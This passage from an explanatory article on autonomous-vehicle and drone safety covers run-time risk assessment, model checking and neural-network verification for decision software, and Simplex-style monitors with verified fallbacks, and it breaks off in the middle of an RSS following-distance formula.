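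The result still depends on the distribution of positions used as input. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) criticises existing methods because they represent moving obstacles with simplified or static distributions, and proposes a risk map that changes over time.

Looking several actions ahead also lets a system avoid places where one mistake would be fatal. *Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects*, by Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues, extends Wardziński's proposal to do this. They give the system general "safety principles", for instance that plastic close to strong heat is dangerous. The system predicts the situations it could reach, checks each against the principles and assigns it a risk, again calculated as probability times severity.

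The vehicle then calculates the risk of choosing its next few actions at random. If one of three permitted actions is fatal, the risk over one random action is 1/3, or 33 per cent. One step earlier, if one of three actions leads to that dangerous situation, the risk over two random actions is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11 per cent. For larger problems, Ertle and colleagues write the probabilities of moving between situations as a matrix **M** and the risks of the situations as a matrix **R**. The product **M**ⁿ**R**ᵀ gives the risk after *n* random actions.

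A test of this approach used a computer game in which a figure on a grid had to reach a door without stepping into acid. Each step added a penalty of 1 point plus the risk in per cent. The shortest route ran alongside the acid, but the planner went around it in nine steps, with a total penalty of about 37 points. The highest risk over two random actions was 11.1 per cent, at a narrow place where no safer route existed. In a harder version with a moving monster, the figure waited for the monster to reach a corner before passing.

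Adding the monster and an emerald to collect raised the number of situations from 23 to 816. Road traffic has far more elements to model. In *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, Gleirscher (2017) combined ten causes of danger, such as a sensor fault, low fuel and a near-collision, and got 7,128 risk states with 51,984 transitions between them. Considering only the direct ways into a dangerous state cut this to 112 states, but any such shortcut needs to be justified in the safety case.

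### Fraunhofer's dynamic risk management

Two institutes of Fraunhofer, a German applied-research organisation, have done much of the later work. In *SINADRA*, Fraunhofer engineers Reich and Trapp (2020) argue that conventional methods assume the worst about a vehicle's surroundings, which prevents autonomous vehicles from performing as well as they could. For example, a car that expects every pedestrian to step into the road has to crawl past a busy pavement. According to Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), pilot studies by German carmakers found that passengers perceived such vehicles as mostly slow and hesitant.

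SINADRA replaces worst-case assumptions with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached to the links. Most prediction methods extrapolate from how a vehicle is already moving, so they detect braking only once it begins. A Bayesian network can also use the reasons for braking, such as a traffic light far ahead that has just turned red, to predict that the car in front will probably brake soon.

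Reich and Wellstein turned the idea into open-source software that classifies the situation, estimates what other road users intend, generates several possible paths for them and calculates the risk. They demonstrated it in the driving simulator CARLA by estimating the risk that a vehicle ahead would brake.

In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, the same group (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) makes this part of a larger scheme that also assesses the vehicle's own capabilities, which worn brakes or a dirty camera can reduce. The control system compares what the situation requires with what the car can currently do, then adjusts its speed or distance. Schneider and colleagues would use this to tune existing rules for safe distances. Designers otherwise fix the settings of these rules in advance, which can make a car overly cautious in situations where human drivers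 routinely leave less room.

The most practical results come from warehouses. In a project with Hitachi, engineers estimated how likely a worker was to step into a vehicle's path from the worker's current task or from how people had previously moved at that spot. Fraunhofer reported in 2023 that the method worked very well in these simple environments, and that Hitachi planned to equip its driverless forklifts with it. The Fraunhofer institutes were still adapting it to complex road traffic. Pedestrian zones fall between warehouses and city streets in complexity, and *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones* describes work to evaluate such models in simulation and on an autonomous shuttle bus.

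The approach is not standard in adaptive software generally. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) observes that such systems rarely consider estimated risk when deciding how to adapt, and argues that they should weigh it alongside cost and benefit.

### What the safety case must now show

With barriers, the developer argues that the list of hazards is good enough and that each barrier works. If the vehicle chooses by comparing risks, the developer has to argue that its estimates are good enough throughout the ODD. For the car behind the cyclist, that requires at least these claims:

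- The car detects the cyclist and the car behind.
- Its predictions give realistic probabilities for what both will do.
- Its list of actions includes a safe one whenever a safe one exists.
- The severity scores are acceptable to the people who bear the risk.
- The calculation finishes while there is still time to act.

The first claim is the most problematic. If the camera system misses the cyclist, the calculated risk of driving on will be low. An independent barrier might still work, but a risk estimate that uses the same camera system as the planner will fail at the same time, so it can't correct the planner's mistake.

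Ertle and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every underlying process is free of faults and that the system's picture of its surroundings is complete, though they acknowledge that neither condition is trivial. They also conclude that if the system's knowledge of what is dangerous can never be complete, evidence that it is safe can come only from experience.

Experience accumulates slowly at this level of detail. In the cyclist example, slowing is the right choice only if the chance of being hit from behind is below 0.002. To be 95 per cent confident of that, testers would need about 1,500 comparable braking manoeuvres without a collision. They would need another set for a wet road or heavier traffic.

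Even proponents of dynamic risk assessment do not rely on it alone to show that a vehicle is safe. Adler writes in *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments* that it is still unclear how to assure that a system will always understand situations well enough to manage all risks. Schneider and colleagues expect some of the risk models to use machine learning themselves, and regard it as an open question whether anyone can make such models as dependable as conventional software. They therefore leave the responsibility for safety with a simpler last line of defence, and hope the risk assessment works well enough that the vehicle hardly ever needs that defence. On this view, dynamic risk assessment mostly allows a vehicle to drive better within limits that a separate safeguard enforces.

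### How good the estimates are

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) compared run-time risk estimates for a simulated car with what happened afterwards. It combined hazard analysis with dynamic assessment by using a bow-tie diagram on board the car. The diagram's central event was approaching an obstruction too fast. The learned driving software was the prevention barrier, and radar-controlled emergency braking was the recovery barrier.

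An ordinary bow-tie diagram gives each barrier a fixed failure probability, but here the probability changed with the conditions. The learned software became less reliable when a camera was blurred or blocked, or when the images looked unlike its training data. The emergency braking became less reliable in rain. The car kept checking these conditions and used them to recalculate its expected number of collisions per minute.

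Hartsell and colleagues compared the risk estimates with the outcomes of 608 simulated drives. Collisions were more frequent when the estimates were higher, but estimates above one collision per minute were too high. The changing estimates fitted the outcomes better than a single fixed rate, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7, even though the researchers had calculated the fixed rate from the actual collisions.

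That fixed rate was 0.829 collisions per minute, which makes the chance of at least one collision in any given minute 1 − e^(−0.829), or about 56 per cent. The result shows that a car can distinguish bad conditions from good ones, but it provides little evidence about the far lower rates a car would need on public roads. Hartsell and colleagues point out that collisions in a mature system usually result from rare combinations of faults and conditions, which random simulation seldom produces. They also assume that the barriers fail independently, and they give no margin of error.

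The risk calculation added little delay, taking only 0.3 milliseconds. The software that checked the camera images raised the time for each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost three metres in the added time.

The group also ran an early test on a simulated underwater vehicle that could adapt to damage. The test produced risk estimates that a fixed safety case would not have contained. When one thruster weakened, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 0.25. It fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters.

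### Cautious bounds

Supporters can reply that a car does not need exact risk estimates, as long as it never underestimates the danger. Tolksdorf and colleagues follow this principle when they draw circles around each vehicle. The principle works well for a rule such as "reject any action whose risk exceeds the limit", because an overestimate only makes the car more careful.

Overestimating harm works less well for choosing between actions. If the car behind the cyclist overestimates the harm from slowing as 0.005 and correctly estimates the harm from following as 0.004, it will follow, although slowing is safer. To be cautious, the car must inflate its harm estimates for all options by the same proportion, or use the bounds only to rule options out. The circles also account only for the shape of the vehicles, so they offer no protection if the predicted positions are wrong.

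Bounds are most useful for road users whom the car can't see. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions that Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reported in 2023 and 2024. In San Francisco, one of its cars hit a passenger car that had been behind a bus, and another hit a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck. In Phoenix, a stopped SUV hid a vehicle turning left. The reports mention only minor injuries and assign no blame.

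Nyberg and colleagues' planner tracks every place where a hidden road user could be, given how fast one could have moved. It rules out places as the car sees more of the junction and finds nobody there. It then prepares a plan with branches, one of which assumes that no one will emerge, while another always allows the car to avoid a collision if someone does. Because the planner predicts what the car will be able to see a moment later, it can drive less cautiously than a planner that assumes the present blind spot will last.

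In a simulated junction, the method guaranteed that the car would avoid collisions. The guarantee assumes that hidden road users obey the traffic rules and that the car correctly detects and tracks everything in its line of sight. It therefore covers a cyclist who is hidden behind a truck and following the rules, but it doesn't hold if the camera system fails to detect a cyclist in plain view.

Another way to handle blind spots is to learn where they are dangerous. The planner in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) adds a penalty of *R* × *v*² at each point along a route, where *R* is the predicted risk from hidden road users and *v* is the speed. Halving the speed past a blind alley cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the car slows down there, much as an experienced driver would. The risk map is also a learned component, so its developer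 must supply the same kinds of evidence for it as for the camera system.

### Explicit uncertainty

A car that estimates its own uncertainty can leave more room when that uncertainty is high. Schneider and colleagues describe software that estimates, from conditions such as fog, how likely a neural network's current output is to be wrong. The estimate is often so high that the vehicle would react too frequently, so researchers combine evidence from several successive moments. Others compare incoming data with the training data and treat a large difference as a warning.

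Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, apply a causal model to a car that parks itself. They start with a hazard analysis and trace a missed pedestrian back to measurable conditions, such as rain, poor light and speed. A Bayesian network links these conditions to the detector's reliability. As the car drives, it feeds its measurements into the network, which estimates the detector's reliability and quantifies the uncertainty of that estimate.

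They also used a program to refine the limits of the ODD from simulated drives, and its output shows why people still need to check such models. For fast driving in heavy rain, two of the rules place the car inside its ODD when the fog reading is 2,615 or lower and outside it when the reading is higher. Their table of units gives fog as visibility in metres, so the rules, read literally, let the car drive in thicker fog but not in clearer air.

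Uncertainty also depends on how much evidence there is for each situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD by conditions such as rain, wind and time of day, and keep a separate record for each combination. With two possible outcomes, success and failure, they calculate the uncertainty after *n* observations as

*u* = 2 / (*n* + 2).

Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in all 998 trials on clear days and all 8 trials on rainy nights. Its success rate is 100 per cent in both cases, but the uncertainty is 0.002 for clear days and 0.2 for rainy nights. A single average over all 1,006 trials would hide this difference. Herd and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects people and other road users in camera images, and found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate hid.

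Trapp, who co-wrote *SINADRA*, and his colleagues now think a single Bayesian network for a whole system is particularly hard to build and maintain. They instead estimate the reliability of one component at a time and leave combining several components to future work. Combining them matters for dynamic risk assessment because the decision to slow down behind the cyclist depends on perception, prediction and braking together.

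### Cooperation between vehicles

Vehicles could remove some of the uncertainty by sharing data. The car behind the cyclist has to estimate whether the vehicle following it will brake in time. That estimate would be much better if the following vehicle transmitted its speed, its braking ability and whether its automatic emergency braking was switched on. A parked bus with sensors could likewise warn of a pedestrian in front of it.

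A message is useful in a safety argument only if the receiver has reason to trust it. Fraunhofer addresses this with conditional safety certificates, which Schneider and colleagues call ConSerts. Experts check in advance what each system can guarantee and under which conditions. In operation, the systems exchange their guarantees and use true-or-false logic to determine what they can safely do together.

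Their example is a hay baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The two machines may come from different manufacturers, and the baler's designers cannot know how reliable every tractor is, so they specify what the baler needs from a tractor in each mode of operation. When a farmer connects the two, the baler checks the tractor's guarantees and might set a lower maximum speed if they are weaker.

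The logic is simple enough for ordinary safety methods, so it is easier to assure than a learned risk model. It works for the baler because the manufacturers have agreed on interfaces and on who is responsible for the combined machine. Schneider and colleagues regard the lack of shared formats and protocols as a major obstacle in other settings. An old car with a distracted driver will send no certificate, so the automated car in front of it still has to estimate the chance of being hit.

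## Proving that the vehicle's decisions obey the rules

The baler and the tractor can determine what is safe because their certificates consist of true-or-false statements. Many of a vehicle's own decisions have the same form, such as whether it may cross a junction, start a descent or taxi to the runway. Engineers can use formal verification to check this kind of logic in every case that can arise.

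One reason to use proof is that testing can't practically cover every case. Suppose a drone's decision software reads twenty yes-or-no signals, such as "person below" and "battery low". These signals have 2²⁰ possible combinations, or slightly more than a million. Testing 10,000 of them covers less than 1 per cent, even before considering the order in which the signals might change. The University of Liverpool's *Verification & Validation*, an outline of its research in this area, treats testing and simulation as partial solutions and relies mainly on formal verification because it is exhaustive.

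With a proof, an assessor no longer has to judge whether the testers chose good scenarios. The assessor can still dispute whether the model matches the real vehicle and whether the property is the right one to prove, but the developer has had to write down both the model and the property.

Proving that a vehicle's decisions obey the rules can still be possible when its perception is learned, as long as people write the program that decides what to do with the perception system's output. That program can be small enough for such a proof.

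### Model checking on a drone with five modes

Much of the work on decision software uses model checking, in which a tool explores every state that a system can reach and tests the property in each one. The parcel drone could have five modes. At each step, the camera system either reports a person or doesn't, and the flight software picks the next mode from this table:

| Present mode | Next mode if no person is reported | Next mode if a person is reported |
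|---|---|---|
| Waiting above the garden | Descending | Waiting above the garden |
| Descending | Lowering the parcel | Climbing |
| Lowering the parcel | Climbing | Lowering the parcel |
| Climbing | Going home | Going home |
| Going home | Going home | Going home |

Engineers write the property in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", ◇ means "at some moment, now or later", and ○ means "at the next step". The rule that the drone must climb away from people becomes

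□((descending ∨ lowering) ∧ person ⇒ ○ climbing),

where ∨ is "or", ∧ is "and" and ⇒ is "implies".

The model checker starts with the drone waiting above the garden and follows both columns from every mode it reaches. There are only ten combinations of mode and report, and one of them breaks the rule. If the garden is empty until the drone starts lowering the parcel and someone then walks out of the house, the drone keeps lowering it. The checker prints this sequence, which engineers call a counterexample. Flight tests could easily miss it, because testers would probably send someone onto the lawn while the drone was still descending. Once the engineers change that entry to "Climbing", the property holds for every sequence of reports, however long.

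Engineers also try to prove that a drone eventually does something useful, because a drone that never leaves its depot obeys every rule about what must never happen. One such property is that the drone eventually goes home, written "◇ going home". The model checker also finds a counterexample to this property, in which someone sunbathing in the garden keeps the drone waiting forever. This is possible because the model doesn't include a battery, so nothing ends the wait.

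The main limit is the number of combinations to check. Each extra yes-or-no signal can double that number, so twenty more signals could turn these ten combinations into more than ten million. Engineers have to leave out detail to keep the check practical, and then justify leaving it out.

### Checking a software pilot against the Rules of the Air

The manufacturer of a crewed aircraft doesn't have to certify the pilot, but if software takes over the pilot's decisions, someone has to show that it decides as a competent pilot would. In the early 2010s, a group at the University of Liverpool and its partners tried to show this by checking software against the Rules of the Air, the British regulations that pilots follow.

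Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, began with three rules:

- When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each turns right.
- Near an airfield, an aircraft makes all its turns to the left unless someone tells it otherwise.
- An aircraft does not taxi without permission.

The first two can conflict, which made them a harder test. The full regulations run to about 15,000 words, and many are hard to turn into logic because they depend on ideas such as likelihood or another pilot's intention. The group also left out rules about specific heights and distances at this stage.

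They first wrote a simple model for SPIN, an established model checker. In the model, the sensor and navigation units raise alerts at arbitrary moments, so SPIN checks every order in which the alerts could arrive. All three rules held, and each check took milliseconds.

The group then rewrote the decision-maker in Gwendolen, a language for software agents, which are programs that choose for themselves how to pursue the goals people set. A Gwendolen agent stores its goals and facts about its situation, which the language calls beliefs. It acts according to a list of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and some actions. Under one of this agent's 44 plans, when it has to deal with an approaching object during normal flight, it sets its direction to the right and switches to emergency avoidance. An assessor can read the stored facts and plans to see why the agent made a decision, but can't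 do the same with the weights of a neural network.

Another tool, AJPF, ran the agent program itself through all its possible branches, which took minutes or hours for each rule. To see whether AJPF would catch a realistic mistake, the group removed the priority that collision avoidance had over navigation. AJPF found the resulting fault, in which the drone would start turning right to avoid another aircraft and then turn left to follow its course.

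They also considered a case in which the agent has good reason to break the rule that it should turn right. If an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a drone that turns right will fly into its path. The improved agent turned left in this case, so the group had to replace the original property with three, for aircraft that intend to turn right, intend to turn left or show no clear intention. The agent satisfied all three. But model checking can't establish whether the new rules are better than the old one, which requires validation.

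### Twenty-three properties and a flight simulator

Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, extended the work to 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air. Others came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the things that a competent pilot does without a written rule. The properties concern what the agent records and commands, so each depends on other parts of the aircraft:

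| Requirement | What the check established | What it took for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right to avoid a head-on collision | After recording an intruder, the agent eventually records a switch to emergency avoidance | The sensor detects the intruder and the route planner chooses a path to the right |
| Do not taxi without permission | The agent never records that it is taxiing without having recorded a clearance | The planner produces only routes that have clearance |
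| Check the fuel before taxiing | The agent never orders a taxi route without a recorded fuel level | The fuel sensor reports the current level |
| Change route if airspace closes | After receiving a notice, the agent eventually records a diversion | The notice is correct and the new route is valid |

Three separate requirements about avoiding other aircraft have the same formula,

□(B(intruder) ⇒ ◇ B(emergency avoidance)),

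where B marks a fact that the agent has recorded. The formula doesn't mention turning right, because the planner handles that. It also has no deadline, so an agent that switched to emergency avoidance a minute after the collision would satisfy it.

To check the rule about staying 500 feet away from other aircraft, the group had to add positions, headings and speeds to the model. In the modelled encounter, an intruder flew straight towards the drone at the same height. The checker repeated the encounter for every whole-metre sensor range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (roughly 16,700 to 20,000 feet), and the two aircraft never came within 500 feet of each other.

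The group compared the model with a detailed flight simulation of the same encounter. With the longest sensor range, the model gave a minimum separation of 1,129 feet, but the simulator gave 820 feet. The model let the drone change its heading instantly. After the group added the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the model gave 929 feet, and the 500-foot rule still held at every sensor range.

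The remaining error of 109 feet is in the unsafe direction, because the model predicts more separation between the aircraft than the simulator does. The aircraft had plenty of room in this encounter. But if the model had predicted a separation of 600 feet with the same error, the check would have passed even though the simulated separation fell to 491 feet.

Adding detail to a model can make the check less thorough. If a single yes-or-no signal represents an intruder aircraft, the checker tries both values in every situation. If the model instead contains a specific intruder on a set course, that aircraft may never appear at certain moments, so the checker never examines how the agent would respond to it then. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models with different amounts of detail.

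The strongest evidence for their approach is that it found a fault that had not shown up in simulated flights. The agent requested the drone's fuel level at three points in the mission but deleted the old reading at only two of them. It could therefore hold two different readings and approve a route that the drone did not have enough fuel to fly. The drone always had enough fuel in the simulator, so the fault had no effect there. The model checker found it in under six minutes. After the group fixed the program, the complete check of that property took about two hours.

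Researchers have since applied formal verification to more elaborate drone software. In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, Humphrey and Muñoz (2024) applied it to ICAROUS, a NASA prototype designed to let engineers add capabilities as separate modules while preserving its safety properties.

### What else on the drone needs checking

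The Liverpool work assumed that the sensors were accurate and that the planner and flight controls did their jobs. Sandor Veres of the University of Sheffield set out what it would take to verify the whole aircraft. Veres (2015), in *Formal verification of small and micro UAS*, divides the problem into six parts:

| Part | What the developer has to show | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and flight dynamics | The drone flies stably in varied weather | Control theory, using a model with known limits on its error |
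| Legal airspace | The drone respects every combination of restrictions it may meet | Models of airspace, weather and traffic |
| Perception | The sensors detect what is around the drone | Several types of sensor covering all directions |
| Situational awareness | The drone interprets the scene and predicts what will happen | Statistical models and automatically generated test situations |
| Decision-making | The decisions are lawful | Model checking, as at Liverpool |
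| Computing hardware | The drone copes with the likeliest hardware failures | Duplicate processors and sensors |

The autopilot is the best understood of these because aircraft designers have worked on flight control for decades. Engineers have used theorem provers, programs that check mathematical arguments step by step, to verify the attitude control of a multi-rotor drone.

For perception, Veres proposes a definition that names no objects. In every direction around the drone, the perception system must find the distance to the nearest surface, up to a radius *R*, and measure how that surface is moving. Veres counts the system as at least equal to a human pilot's perception if it does this throughout the flight, within the legally accepted human reaction time and out to the legally accepted range of human sight.

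A developer could write this requirement down without defining a pedestrian, but showing that real sensors meet it is harder. Veres points out that cameras have trouble with large uniform surfaces, and suggests adding laser and ultrasonic sensors. Thin objects such as washing lines could also be difficult. The definition also treats a person and a garden table alike, although the parcel drone may need to keep much further from the person.

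Veres, McAree and Aitken concluded in *On the complexity of formal verification of small and micro UAS* (2016) that computers of the time could easily handle the probabilistic verification of a complete drone. They may well be right about the computing, but a probabilistic proof also needs a figure for how often perception fails, which faster computers can't provide.

Holger Voos of the University of Luxembourg and Nico Hochgeschwender, formerly a research professor at the German university H-BRS, have worked on the safety of the operation as a whole. Voos co-wrote *On SORA for High Risk UAV Operations under New EU Regulations* with Habibi, Venkateswara Rao and colleagues. The paper considers an automated approach to SORA. Hochgeschwender managed his university's part of a project on teams of drones that inspect aircraft.

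The University of York's *Safe Airframe Inspection using Multiple UAVs (SAFEMUV)* explains that teams of drones are difficult to assure because one drone may fail, the drones may have inconsistent pictures of the scene, they share a small space, and their communication is unreliable. The project used SORA to set safety objectives and built a tool that generates simulated worlds and searches for scenarios that disrupt the mission, a technique called fuzzing. According to H-BRS's *Prof. Dr Nico Hochgeschwender*, the demonstration would use a simulator, an indoor flight arena and an outdoor area at Luxembourg Airport.

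Fuzzing can find failures but can't prove that none remain. Exhaustive checking, however, needs computation that grows very quickly with the number of drones in a team. Five copies of the five-mode parcel drone, each with ten combinations of mode and report, have 100,000 joint combinations even if no radio message is lost.

### Proving a property of a neural network

When the planner is also learned, there are no readable plans to check, so researchers have tried to prove properties of the neural networks directly. Their best-known test case is ACAS Xu, an FAA-sponsored collision-avoidance system for drones.

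ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table that took up more than two gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and the speeds of both. It scores each of five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

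In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that could prove properties of these networks. One property was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. The property applies when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and on a heading almost opposite to the drone's. The drone must also be flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the other aircraft at 960 or more.

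Each neuron in these networks calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. If the solver had a list of which neurons have positive sums, it could reduce the network to linear equations, which are easy to handle. The problem is difficult because the solver doesn't have that list in advance.

A made-up network with one input and two neurons shows how a solver deals with that. The input *x* is the distance to an obstacle in kilometres, and the neurons calculate

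*h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 1).

The output is *y* = 1.5 − *h*₁ + *h*₂, and the drone turns away if *y* is positive. The property to prove is that it turns away at every distance from 0 to 2 kilometres.

1. The solver puts bounds on each neuron. Here *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2, and *h*₂ between 0 and 1, so *y* could be as low as 1.5 − 2 + 0 = −0.5. This doesn't prove the property.
2. It looks for neurons that never switch. Since *x* is never negative, *h*₁ always equals *x*.
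3. It splits the other neuron into two cases. If *x* is at most 1, then *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = 1.5 − *x*, which is at least 0.5. If *x* is greater than 1, then *h*₂ = *x* − 1 and *y* = 0.5.

The output is positive in both cases, so the property holds for every distance in the range, including those between test points. The bound in the first step was too pessimistic because it combined values of *h*₁ and *h*₂ that never occur together.

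Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons of this type, so splitting all of them would give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoided most of these by splitting a neuron only when it couldn't make progress otherwise. It proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which it applied, and found an input for which one network broke a different rule.

The head-on property is quite narrow. At those speeds, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart at the same height would meet in less than a second. The proof shows that the advice is sensible in that situation, but it hardly shows that the drone would avoid the collision, which depends on all the earlier advice and on how the aircraft responds to it.

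Verification tools have improved greatly since then. By 2025, the ACAS Xu networks were a routine test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools. The competition allows about two minutes for each ACAS Xu problem, and the best tools solve nearly all of them. Leading tools such as α,β-CROWN need far fewer splits because they calculate tighter bounds than those in the first step above, often on graphics processors. They can prove some properties of image networks with millions of weights.

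### Why there is no formula for a pedestrian

The inputs to ACAS Xu have a physical meaning, so engineers can write down the situation that concerns them. A camera image, however, is a long list of pixel values, and nobody knows a formula that separates the lists that show a pedestrian from the rest. If developers had one, they could program it instead of training a network.

Researchers usually prove something weaker. They take a photograph **x**₀ in which the network finds a person, and prove that it still finds one in every image **x** for which

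|*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ| ≤ *ε* at every pixel *i*.

Here *ε* is a small change in brightness. The proof covers a vast number of images, all nearly identical to one photograph. A photograph of another person in another coat is far outside the range. Some researchers study changes closer to what a drone will encounter, such as camera movement or different lighting, but they still start from a sample of photographs. Faster solvers can handle larger networks and larger changes, but they don't provide the missing definition of a pedestrian.

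The same problem limits proofs about decisions. In the model of the parcel drone, "person" means that the camera system reports a person. If the camera system misses a child, the drone can lower a parcel onto the child while obeying the proven rule. If engineers add missed detections to the model and state the rule in terms of people who are actually present, the checker will return a counterexample.

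A wrong requirement causes the same problem. As far as Rushby could tell, Boeing's MCAS software did what its requirements specified, so a proof that it met them would have succeeded.

### Proof for decisions, other evidence for perception

Supporters of formal verification can accept all this and still defend a more limited role for it. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls analysis of the layer that applies the rules "necessary, though not sufficient" for confidence in autonomous aircraft. Louise Dennis, one of the Liverpool researchers, develops the idea in a later keynote paper, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*. She proposes model-checking the agent's choices, using a monitor to check the assumptions about the environment during operation, and combining the result with separate verification of the other components.

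Probability shows what this division achieves. If a proof establishes that a rule holds whenever assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ hold, then

P(rule broken) ≤ P(*A*₁ fails) + … + P(*A*ₙ fails).

Suppose the camera system misses a person in the garden once in 1,000 deliveries, and the motors fail to lift the drone clear once in 100,000. If the proof assumes only that neither failure happens, the drone breaks the rule in at most 0.101 per cent of such deliveries. Without the proof, the developer would have to add an unknown amount for faults in the decision software.

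Unlike multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities, this calculation doesn't require the failures to be independent. But it adds the probabilities, so the assumption most likely to fail largely determines the result. Perfect motors would reduce the bound only from 0.101 to 0.1 per cent. The developer still has to support the figure for the camera system with trials and evidence about its training data.

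The value of a proof therefore depends on where failures are likely to come from. Clearances, fuel checks and diversions interact in many ways, and the Liverpool fuel fault shows that simulation can miss a mistake in that kind of logic. A proof seems well worth the effort for such logic, even though developers have to repeat the checks when they change the program. For a vehicle that mostly just follows a path and stops for people, most of the danger probably comes from perception errors, so a proof about the decision to stop removes only a small part of it.

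The division also works only if the vehicle has a separate decision program. If a company instead trains one network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, the Liverpool method has no plans to examine, and the developer has to check the network's commands from outside.

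## Guarding a learned controller with a simpler monitor

A learned controller does not need to be verified if a run-time monitor can check and overrule it. The developer instead applies the strict verification methods to the monitor and to a simple fallback, such as braking to a stop.

A simple monitor can guard a complex controller because checking is often much easier than driving. Driving through a city may take a network with millions of weights, while checking whether the car is too close to the one in front takes only a distance, two speeds and a few lines of arithmetic. Engineers can write requirements for those few lines, trace the code to the requirements, test it and prove properties of it. The same monitor can also guard a retrained controller, because it doesn't depend on how the controller works. According to *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer,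 2026), the best-known design of this kind, Simplex, began as a way to update a controller safely during operation.

### The four parts of a Simplex design

*GURU* (2026) credits Simplex to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and describes its spread to aircraft and spacecraft. The design has four parts:

1. The complex controller, which may be learned, proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates whether that action would keep the vehicle within safe limits.
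3. The switching rule passes the action on if it would, and otherwise hands control to the fallback.
4. The fallback, which engineers have verified, carries out a simple manoeuvre.

The fallback can do less than the controller. Braking in a straight line may be all a car needs for a few seconds, even though a car that could do nothing else would be useless as a taxi.

Sha also co-authored a recent variant, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026). When the learned planner's plan breaks a limit, the monitor reports which one and requests another plan. The fallback takes over only if the second plan also fails. The proof that the chosen action is always safe assumes that every action that passes the check is really safe, that the vehicle starts in a state from which the fallback works, that the fallback keeps it in such states, and that the monitor is operating within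 the conditions for which it was designed.

The proof covers one decision at a time. To keep the vehicle safe over a whole journey, the check must also reject any action that would leave the fallback unable to work a moment later, even if the action itself does no harm.

### Switching while the fallback still works

Suppose the parcel drone is flying at 15 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area. Its fallback brakes at 3 m/s², and 0.4 seconds pass between a measurement and the start of braking. To stop, the drone needs

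15 × 0.4 + 15² / (2 × 3) = 43.5 metres.

A monitor that waits for the drone to cross the boundary would detect every violation but too late to prevent it. It has to switch at least 43.5 metres before the boundary. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 2 m/s², the drone needs about 62 metres to stop, so switching at 43.5 metres would let it overshoot the boundary by almost 19 metres.

Engineers call the set of states from which the fallback can still succeed its recoverable region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that the quality of the switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe this region. If they underestimate it, the monitor takes over when it doesn't need to, and if they overestimate it, the fallback fails. They can calculate a simplified region in advance, or have the vehicle work out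 which states it could reach next while it is operating. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls the second method real-time reachability. It can be less cautious, but the calculation has to finish in time.

Military jets provide the best evidence that late switching can work. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The complex controller here is a human pilot, who, like a learned controller, cannot be verified. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It takes over only when this recovery manoeuvre is about to become impossible, because pilots who fly low on purpose would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. In 2016, a trainee over Arizona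 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of the resulting dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

The jets have two advantages over a car, though. The ground doesn't move, so a map can replace perception, and the sky above the aircraft is nearly always empty.

### A rule for following another car

A car's monitor needs rules for dealing with moving objects. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) describes RSS as fixed rules, based on physics and geometry, that should eliminate crashes if everyone on the road follows them, or at least make it easier to assign blame.

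One rule gives the minimum distance behind another car in the same lane:

*d* = *v*ᵣ*t* + *at*²/2 + (*v*ᵣ + *at*)²/(2*b*ₘᵢₙ) − *v*𝒻²/(2*b*ₘₐₓ).

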